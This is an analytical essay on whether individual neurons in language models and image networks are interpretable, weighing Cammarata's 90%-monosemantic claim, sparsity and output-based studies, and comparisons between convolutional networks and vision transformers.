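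A V shape is a plausible account of what the neuron detects, and it covers foxes and flames, which "cats and cars" doesn't. But people find common themes easily, and a sufficiently abstract shape can connect almost any two objects. Olah and colleagues had also found that the neuron responds to cats' legs, which fit a V less obviously. Plain drawings of V's, without fur or metal, would be a good test, as drawn arcs were for the curve detectors.

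Cammarata also rejects the circuit that first suggested superposition in InceptionV1, in which a car signal spreads across several dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" in this combination of neurons, some later neuron would have to read the combination to recover the car signal. He reports that none does, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

On the new reading, the supposed dog neurons detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking into the lens. Leiphone describes how AI agents traced gradients through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They found that the signal went on to later circuits for both cars and dogs. This is a stronger argument than the one about the V shape, because it concerns how the network uses the neurons and not only what the images that activate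 them most have in common.

Other evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 remains, notably the missing curve detectors that Gorton found with sparse autoencoders. But according to Leiphone, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded to a range several times as broad as the original neurons did, and he suspects that the autoencoders create some of what they seem to uncover. Gorton's missing detectors could also be simple sums of existing neurons. In a smooth family, adding the outputs of two neighbouring curve neurons can give a detector for an angle between them, even if the network hasn't stored a hidden feature. This explanation works less well for the widest gaps in the family, and it doesn't explain why the double-curve neuron split into two single curves more clearly as the penalty on activity rose.

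### How unlike things come to share a neuron

Some neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Under the superposition account, the grouping is largely arbitrary. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern, then also responds to something related to it, and then to something related to that.

His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which is what "diy" means. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, while someone who knew about "diy" would understand how the two are connected. Leiphone illustrates the same process with a neuron that first detects rapeseed flowers, then yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli.

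With enough steps, one can connect anything to anything, so a plausible chain isn't sufficient evidence. The hypothesis makes the stricter prediction that, during training, the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself". Cammarata first suggested the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched neurons develop. He now says that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. When he followed the least readable neurons in the retrained InceptionV1, they too were starting to respond to things related to what they already responded to. This evidence would be much more convincing if it came from a random sample of neurons, with the links written down before anyone checked the order in which the responses appeared.

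Recursive generalization also affects how researchers count interpretable neurons. If GPT-4 had described this neuron as firing on "iy", the description would have scored lower for missing "do it yourself". Cammarata counts a main function and small, related ones as a single function. Two people could therefore agree on which inputs activate a neuron and still disagree about whether it is interpretable.

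### Nine poles in ten

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

He counts poles because these models have gated neurons:

$$a_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_n \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}_n \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

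The first factor is the gate. When $\mathbf{g}_n \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is large and positive, the gate is open, and the sign of $\mathbf{u}_n \cdot \mathbf{x}$ determines which pole is active. When $\mathbf{g}_n \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is negative, SiLU stays between about −0.28 and 0, so the neuron usually adds little. GPT-2's activation function outputs values close to zero for negative inputs, so each of its neurons effectively has one pole.

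This matters for the percentage. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in only $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of neurons. Even those neurons can have two different jobs, one for each sign. The 2023 survey and the 2026 audit also differ in other ways:

| | 2023 survey | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Method of description | GPT-4, from a few excerpts | AI agents that inspect activations, trace connections and run experiments |
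| Unit counted | Neuron | Pole |
| Standard | Description accounts for over half of the variance in activation | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |
| Share that passed | About 1.7% | About 90% |

Any of these differences could raise the share. Researchers could separate their effects by running the new agents on GPT-2 XL or scoring Qwen3-32B by the 2023 method.

A smaller test used standards closer to the older ones. DeepTech深科技 reports that agents took descriptions of 200 randomly drawn neurons and wrote new examples that should excite each neuron, along with near misses that were similar in meaning but shouldn't. Among the descriptions that the researchers could properly evaluate, 76% of the examples excited the neuron strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. In the 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL's best-explained neurons, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted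 its description. The increase from 64% to 76% probably understates the improvement, because the newer test used randomly drawn neurons and required strong activations, while the audit covered only neurons from the top 0.6% and counted any activation above zero. The results suggest a substantial improvement, though a much smaller one than the jump from 1.7% to 90%.

The count also depends on how carefully someone looks. One of the *Titanic* neuron's apparent extra meanings turned out to be firing before the word "boat". The tool didn't show this because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata takes this as a sign that imperfect tools create many apparent extra meanings. When he looked more closely at small samples of strong activations, about 97% weren't arbitrary mixtures. He considers a single score unimportant, but says he kept a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without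 one.

The essay drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. That description is fair to the 90% figure, which came from preliminary audits that were flexible about what counts as one job, but less fair to the retraining experiment, which others can repeat. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier replicated part of the work by Bricken and colleagues, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Both reports date from October 2026, the month before the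 first detailed supporting studies appeared.

### Sparsity, modes and predictions

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its MLP layers into many small networks called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts, and one shared expert is always on. The researchers tested, in turn, three ways neurons could have turned out to be a hopeless unit of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs, or no description might predict their activations.

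They first set the weakest activations to zero. The experts chosen for a given token have 4,096 neurons in each layer, and keeping only the strongest 320, or 7.8%, raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Oikarinen and Weng found that the 10% of images that activated a ResNet-50 neuron most strongly accounted for only 31% of its impact. These measures differ too much to compare directly, since one switches off many weak activations together and the other adds up the effects of single neurons. But the results don't suggest that strong activations matter less in language models than in image networks.

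An anonymous group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rose:

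| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model therefore needs almost as many neurons for a single token as GPT-2 XL has in total. The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported also leaves out the shared expert, which they didn't reduce. If it is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all neurons together, the model needed 12%.

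Neither study of sparsity directly shows how readable the neurons are, because a neuron could fire rarely and still fire on unrelated things. Li and colleagues found sparse activity even in a network trained on random pixels, which contain no meaningful patterns for a neuron to represent. Sparsity makes a network easier to study because there is less to examine at each step, but other tests are needed to show that the neurons are readable.

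In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens when measured on the text the router sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when K-means grouped the same tokens in place of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from sorting the tokens in advance. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. It also can't explain the 90% for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

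Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network made each neuron fire and which later parts used its output. They grouped firings with similar circuits into what they call modes. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect, and the others had a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

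Hesse and colleagues used a similar idea on ResNet-50's clock-and-cauliflower channel. Tests like this could compare image networks and language models more fairly, because they depend less on whether a person sees what two inputs have in common. They still depend on how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode.

In the last set of tests, agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to decide whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. That is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge makes 5% errors on both kinds of passage. Of the passages it picks out, the share that really excite the neuron is

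$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 2\%$$

The judge would find nearly every passage that excites the neuron, along with about fifty times as many that don't.

Predicting strong activations token by token is harder. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and Tigges and colleagues found that putting in activations simulated from the neuron's description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This test resembles the most demanding one in the GPT-2 XL survey, where most descriptions scored close to zero on random text. However, the 73% covers only the ranges in which the neuron is highly active, while the older scores covered activations of every size.

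Agents also used the descriptions to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These texts are similar to the optimised pictures that were so useful in image networks, with the advantage that people can read them. Like those pictures, they guarantee little about a neuron's other responses.

The choice of text matters for all of these tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests trying unusual ones, such as random words, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around safety training. If descriptions worked only on familiar text, they would fail where people most need to know what a model is doing. The post doesn't report any measurements, but the BERT units whose apparent meaning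 changed from one collection of text to another are a good reason to measure a share such as 90% on several kinds of text.

### Judging neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output rather than at the inputs that activate it. This contribution is always a multiple of the same vector $\mathbf{v}_n$, so it can have a simple meaning even when the inputs look unrelated, as with the "John" neuron. Choi and colleagues, at the research laboratory Transluce, had produced automated descriptions of neurons in modern models in 2024, including the description that missed "John".

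To read the vector, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that shows how much each part of a later vector would change if one nudged each part of an earlier one. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions in a layer $\ell$ and applies the average to the neuron's vector:

$$\mathbf{v}_n \;\mapsto\; \bar{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{v}_n$$

The result shows which tokens the neuron tends to promote further on. By this measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

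The J-lens gives every position equal weight, although some add so much noise that they corrupt the average, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. A better lens could therefore raise or lower the 1% figure.

The output standard also differs from the one usually applied to image networks, where researchers asked what excites a neuron. Applying it only to language models would make them look more interpretable for the same reason that lenient input tests made image networks look more interpretable. The closest equivalents for images are the experiments in which Bau and colleagues switched units off and watched the classifications or generated pictures change.

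In a second study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the labels are useful. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their J-lens readings, then used the neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour. This is a clear advance on the 2023 audit, where descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons hardly helped to find useful ones, but the study tested neurons chosen for a purpose rather than typical neurons.

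### From readable neurons to a readable model

Most behaviour depends on many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which may be why changing a single "year" neuron in GPT-2 XL did not visibly affect the answer. The neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so people could still interpret them. Arora and colleagues at Transluce had earlier traced whole circuits in terms of neurons, and inneratom-ai credit that work with showing that such circuits can be sparse and faithful, meaning that a small set of neurons can account well for what the model does.

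Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. This is compatible with 90% of poles having one main job. Suppose that explaining some computation required reading 100 neurons, and that each had an independent 90% chance of being readable. The chance that all of them were readable would be

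$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.003\%$$

This is deliberately strict, because a useful explanation can leave out some neurons, and understanding most of a circuit often helps with the rest. But even if every neuron were interpretable, someone would still have to work out how they combine, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token.

Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a complete solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Some features may exist only as combinations of neurons. One possible example is the phrase "social security" in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, where each neuron involved also fires on other, seemingly unrelated phrases. Either those phrases have a connection nobody has noticed, as Cammarata's account would suggest, or some language neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of phrases. Watching the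 same neurons develop during training could help decide between these explanations.

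## Does the gap follow the network or the data?

Convolutional image networks and language models differ in both design and data, so comparing them can't show which difference makes neurons readable. Vision transformers help to separate the two because they process images with a design similar to that of language models. Their neurons should be about as hard to read as those of language models if the design explains the gap, and about as readable as those of convolutional image networks if the data explain it.

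### Four combinations

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional network** | Many studies, from hand analysis of single neurons to counts over whole layers | Almost nothing beyond the character-level networks of Na and colleagues |
| **Transformer** | Human tests, automated scores and blind ratings | Automated surveys and human ratings |

Let $R$ be the share of readable neurons according to one fixed test. The gap then splits into two parts:

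$$R_{\text{conv, images}} - R_{\text{transformer, text}} = \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{conv, images}} - R_{\text{transformer, images}}\big)}_{\text{effect of design}} + \underbrace{\big(R_{\text{transformer, images}} - R_{\text{transformer, text}}\big)}_{\text{effect of data}}$$

One could also separate the effects of network and data by studying convolutional networks that read text, and the answer might be different. For example, small windows could help a network form interpretable neurons for pictures but not for sentences, in which case the effect of the design would depend on the data. Nobody can check this yet because the table has almost no results for convolutional networks that read text.

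The equation also assumes that all the networks are tested in the same way. Several studies have done this for convolutional networks and vision transformers, so there is decent evidence on the effect of network design. There is much less evidence on the effect of data, because researchers rarely score image neurons and text neurons in the same way.

### One human task for nine image networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured how well people could predict what excites a neuron. Participants saw nine images that activate the neuron very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly or negatively. They had to pick which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the neuron more. The score is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50%.

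Six of the nine networks were GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), ResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B. The other three were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained the way CLIP was, on 400 million images with text, and a ResNet-50 trained to withstand images altered to fool it. The researchers picked about 84 neurons at random from each network and had 30 people judge each one. They collected over 130,000 responses, and 76,000 passed their quality checks.

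All nine networks scored about 80% when the reference images were photographs. ViT-B and ConvNeXt did worse than GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. So on this test, vision transformers look much like convolutional networks. ConvNeXt is convolutional and also did worse, which suggests that a lack of convolution wasn't the reason for ViT-B's lower score.

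A score of 80% sounds better than it is. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, and they recognise it in a share $k$ of trials, they are right with probability

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

and a score of 80% means they recognised the pattern in only 60% of trials. The same formula makes small differences look larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice, which corresponds to 20 points in $k$. A moderate effect of design could therefore have gone unnoticed.

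The task is also easy because both new images come from the extremes of activation. Scores dropped sharply for images drawn from around the 99th percentile of activations, and further at the 95th. The researchers tried this only with ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, so it's unclear whether weaker activations are as hard to predict in vision transformers as in convolutional networks.

The choice of layers adds some uncertainty. The researchers took neurons only from the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet, only from the MLP layers in the vision transformers, and from convolution layers, normalisation layers and block outputs in the other networks. ConvNeXt applies its activation function only in the wide layer inside each block, so many of its sampled units may have come from places where the activation function doesn't make individual axes special. This might be why ConvNeXt did poorly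 here, although Cammarata found nearly all late neurons readable in a retrained network that reportedly used this design.

The researchers couldn't use optimised pictures to compare the two designs, because the standard method produced no coherent images for vision transformers and they didn't trust the one published alternative, which relied on adding large amounts of noise. As with language models, the lack of such pictures could make vision transformers' neurons seem less readable than they are. It didn't affect the 80% figure, which came from photographs, and photographs helped people more than optimised pictures did in every convolutional network tested.

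Four of the nine networks form a two-by-two comparison, with ResNet-50 and ViT-B each trained both on ImageNet and as CLIP. In the two CLIP versions, later layers were clearly more interpretable than earlier ones. The ImageNet versions showed this pattern only weakly, if at all. So how interpretability changed with depth depended more on the training than on whether the network was convolutional. But CLIP training changes both the images and the goal, so the comparison can't show which produced the pattern.

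Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which neurons people find easy to interpret. In the convolutional networks, neurons with more sharply localised responses were no easier, and neither were neurons that are active less often. The first result is evidence against a simple version of the spatial argument, although the 2026 study of six vision transformers found that models with more local features were easier to interpret. The second is weaker evidence about the density argument, because a rarely active neuron may respond to one rare thing or to several.

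### An automatic score for 835 networks

Nine networks are too few to separate design from size, accuracy and training. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program. It uses a model of how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the new images that activate the neuron strongly and weakly, let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the two sets of reference images, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between an image and a set. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

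$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-) - s(q^-, E^+) + s(q^-, E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. The score of a neuron is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The correlation between the program's scores and people's scores was 0.98 across the conditions of the human study. For single neurons it was 0.80, and noise in the human scores would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to choose neurons that people should find very easy or very hard, and new participants did.

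They applied the score to more than 70 million neurons in 835 image networks, including many vision transformers and convolutional networks. The network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet again scored highest, this time with all neurons included except those in its first and last layers, so the choice of layers in the human study can't fully explain its good result. Among the nine original networks, the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt seem to rank lowest.

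This narrow range is probably the best evidence that convolution isn't the main reason for readable image neurons. If transformers made neurons unreadable in general, the vision transformers should have scored far below the other networks. The best neurons in different networks had similar scores, and most of the variation came from the worst ones. Some networks had a separate group of neurons that scored barely above chance.

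More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This complicates comparisons between old convolutional networks and newer transformers, which are usually more accurate. The same pattern appeared when the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through ImageNet and then declined, although its design and images stayed the same. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a lower score can mean that a neuron detects something harder to recognise, not that it has several unrelated meanings.

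Neurons in relatively wide layers scored higher, as superposition would predict if features have less need to share neurons when a layer has more of them. Linear layers, the kind that transformers use, scored slightly higher than convolutional layers. Both findings compare layers that also differ in other ways, such as depth. Still, the second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that small filters and shared weights make neurons interpretable.

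Neither the program nor the human task has an equivalent for text. Either could give a neuron a high score even if a written description predicted its activations badly, because telling two extremes apart is much easier than predicting every activation. So a score of 0.85 for a vision transformer can't be compared with the 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 explained well.

### When people solve the task without understanding the neuron

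Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, noticed that people can choose correctly for the wrong reason. If all the images that activate a neuron weakly show monkeys, and one of the two new images also shows a monkey, people can pick the other one without knowing what the neuron detects. The automatic score probably shares this weakness, since a program would also rate two pictures of monkeys as similar.

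To reduce the problem, the researchers chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from closely related categories. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 392 of them completed the task successfully. Some participants judged neurons, while others judged directions in the same layers that a program had learned from the activations:

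| Network and task | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx Z D^{T}, \qquad Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0$$

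Each column of $D$ is a direction, given as a mixture of neurons, and $Z$ contains how strongly each image activates each direction. For every neuron in the study, the researchers learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated that neuron most, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had about equally interpretable neurons, but ResNet-50's learned directions were more interpretable than VGG-16's. Colin and colleagues think this is because ResNet-50 has more superposition, which hides readable features from anyone who looks only at neurons. To test this, they measured how closely each direction lines up with a single neuron, using the Hoyer metric, which here is 1 for a direction along a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16.

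To see what these numbers mean, suppose a layer has 256 neurons and a direction is spread evenly over $m$ of them. Its score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{256} - \sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{256} - 1} = \frac{16 - \sqrt{m}}{15}$$

so 0.40 corresponds to 100 neurons and 0.45 to about 86. The difference between the two networks is statistically clear but small, and in both of them the typical direction is a long way from any single neuron. Some of this spread may come from the method, which doesn't directly penalise directions for using many neurons.

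These experiments didn't test transformers, but they show that two convolutional networks trained on the same photographs can differ in how well their features line up with neurons, and that a test of neurons alone can miss the difference. The studies by Zimmermann and colleagues found only a small gap between vision transformers and convolutional networks, but the features of the two designs might differ more, in either direction. The earlier results still hold for the narrower question of whether the neurons themselves are readable.

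### Curve detectors without convolution

Features in vision transformers can closely resemble those in convolutional networks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three vision transformers in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*: one trained on labelled images, one trained as CLIP, and DINOv2. They labelled about 6,600 features by hand and found that early layers mostly had features for colours, lines and other simple patterns, while later layers had features for objects and their parts.

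The researchers found curve detectors in the second layer of the transformer trained on labelled images. They repeated the test from InceptionV1, measuring each feature's response as a curve turns. Each detector responded most strongly to one range of angles, and together the detectors covered the full circle. The researchers then traced how a detector for the upper half of a curve forms. Colour contrasts combine into a line detector, lines combine into a simple curve detector, and lines and curves combine into the more complex one. Curve detectors form in much the same way in InceptionV1.

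A vision transformer has no small filters sliding over the picture, yet it learned curve detectors from photographs, which supports the view that the data determine which features a network learns. But the transformer's detectors are autoencoder features, which generally combine many coordinates of the residual stream, whereas many of InceptionV1's curve detectors are single neurons. The data could explain why a network represents curves, while its design determines whether a curve gets its own neuron.

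Some features did depend on the network's design. One early feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls within a single one of the patches into which the transformer cuts the image. A convolutional filter moves in smaller steps, so it is less sensitive to the corner's exact position. The transformers also had features for particular rows, columns or patches, which come from the position signals that a transformer adds to its input. Language models have similar features.

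Kim and colleagues then compared features with what they call raw neurons. For each layer, they mixed 640 displays of features and neurons and rated each display as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it showed. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated displays. Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable in every layer. A small set of features also accounted for the model's classifications much better than a small set of neurons. On a scale where 100% is a full account, features reached 94.1% and neurons 61.4% for the transformer trained on labelled images, compared with 82.3% and 32.4% for CLIP.

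The "raw neurons" in this study were probably coordinates of the residual stream, since the researchers trained their autoencoders and built their circuits there. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates could be hard to interpret whatever the data. These poor results are therefore weak evidence about neurons in the MLP layers, which are the fair counterpart to InceptionV1's channels. The study also rated no convolutional network, so we can't conclude from it that vision transformers are less interpretable.

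### Are vision transformers more polysemantic?

Kim and colleagues say in their introduction that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, and they cite three works as support. One is a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues about small language models. Another, *Toy Models of Superposition*, discusses InceptionV1, language models and toy networks. Neither measures polysemantic neurons in vision transformers, so at most they give a reason to expect them.

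The remaining source is Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, who did work with both kinds of image network. They take the images that activate a neuron most, crop them to the relevant part, and have a model such as CLIP turn each crop into a vector that represents its meaning. They sort the vectors into two groups and add up each group, which gives the vectors $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$. With two groups, their measure of polysemanticity comes down to

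$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{g}_1 \cdot \mathbf{g}_2}{\|\mathbf{g}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_2\|}$$

If both groups show wheels, the vectors point in nearly the same direction and the result is close to 0. If one group shows wheels and the other shows unrelated animals, the result is much higher.

Dreyer and colleagues emphasise their finding that wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised neurons with a single meaning. The network they single out for its polysemantic neurons, VGG-16, is convolutional. These results don't rule out a difference between the two designs, but they give little support to the general claim that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

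A difference between designs on this measure would also be hard to interpret. For convolutional networks, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image by tracing which pixels contributed to the activation. For vision transformers, where that method wasn't available, they cropped using an enlarged version of the coarse activation map. If these crops contain more irrelevant background, their vectors will differ more and the transformer's neurons will look more polysemantic.

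The measure also compares images by meaning rather than by shape. If Cammarata is right that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V, the measure would still separate cats from cars and probably rate the neuron as polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues describe a similar case in two versions of ResNet-50. One version has a neuron for a mop-like texture and uses it to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. The other version, which was trained more extensively and is more accurate, has a neuron specific to the dog. Whether the mop neuron is polysemantic or simply broad, the networks' design and training images don't explain the difference.

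The link with accuracy is the opposite of the one in the study of 835 networks, where more accurate networks had lower scores. The results may differ because the two studies covered different networks, or because a neuron could become both more specialised and harder to recognise, for instance if it changes from detecting a colour to detecting the coat of one breed of dog. The studies agree about width, which is more useful here because it links readable neurons to how much room a network has for its features.

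### Image and text neurons in the same layers

Studying a model that reads both images and text comes closest to a controlled test of the data's effect. The 2025 study *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* examined LLaVA, which turns an image into tokens and passes them through a language model along with the text prompt. Image and text tokens go through the same MLP layers. The researchers sorted the neurons into visual, text and shared groups, according to which tokens activate them. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers scored those descriptions as explanations.

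Visual and text neurons in such a model share an activation function, a width and a residual stream, so comparing them controls for more at once than any comparison between separate networks. If the visual neurons were much easier to explain, the network's design couldn't be the reason.

Two other differences remain besides the data. The language model inside LLaVA learned from text before it received any images, so its visual neurons developed in a network already organised around words. A vision transformer also processes the images before the language model receives them. A token for a patch of fur may therefore already encode that the picture shows a dog, in which case the language model's neurons have less to compute. The visual neurons could be readable because of the vision transformer's earlier processing.

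Sorting the neurons also affects the comparison. A neuron that responds to dogs in pictures and to legal terms in text goes into the mixed group, which removes some of the most polysemantic neurons from the image and text groups. The mixed neurons are scored separately on image and text tokens, so a description doesn't have to predict how strongly a neuron responds to pictures relative to words.

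Predicting activations also differs between image and text tokens. Neighbouring patches of an image often show the same object, so a description such as "dogs" can be right about dozens of tokens at once. In text, a neuron may fire on one word and not on the next. The study used a separate method to simulate the activations of visual neurons, and differences between the simulators could also shift the scores. A difference in scores between visual and text neurons would therefore be only weak evidence about whether images produce more readable neurons.

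### How much is left for design

Comparisons among image networks count against convolution as the main cause of the gap. Vision transformers did nearly as well as convolutional networks in the human task, and the automatic scores of 835 networks are close together. Oikarinen and Weng's descriptions also predicted the activations of neurons in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, almost as well as those in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They did much worse on the larger ViT-L/32, so the neurons of some vision transformers may be considerably harder to describe, though the ViT-B/16 result shows that this isn't true of all of them.

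Other design choices do matter. Changing the activation function in language models raised the share of neurons that raters could interpret, and retraining a network of InceptionV1's size with newer design changes made its last layer far easier to interpret. Wider layers also seem to help. Networks of either type can have these properties, so the labels "convolutional" and "transformer" leave out much of what affects interpretability.

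Ruling out convolution as the main cause doesn't establish that the data are responsible, because the image and language models also differ in training goal and size. The vision transformers in these studies learned to classify images or match them with text, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. Predicting text may require a network to store far more separate facts than sorting photographs into a thousand classes, so the training goal could matter as much as the kind of input. Most of the image networks are also much smaller than GPT-2 XL. ViT-B has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in total, about an eighth as many as GPT-2 XL.

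The measurement explanation also fits the results. If neurons in most networks are about equally interpretable, and the old gap came from comparing a lenient test with a strict one, vision transformers and convolutional networks should score alike on the same test. They should also score alike if the data explanation is right. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test language models with the task already used on image networks. They could show people nine passages that strongly activate a neuron and nine that don't, then ask which of two new passages belongs with the first set. If people scored about 80% on random neurons from GPT-2 XL, most of the gap would have come from the tests. A score near 50% would mean that something about text, or about learning to predict it, makes the neurons harder to interpret.
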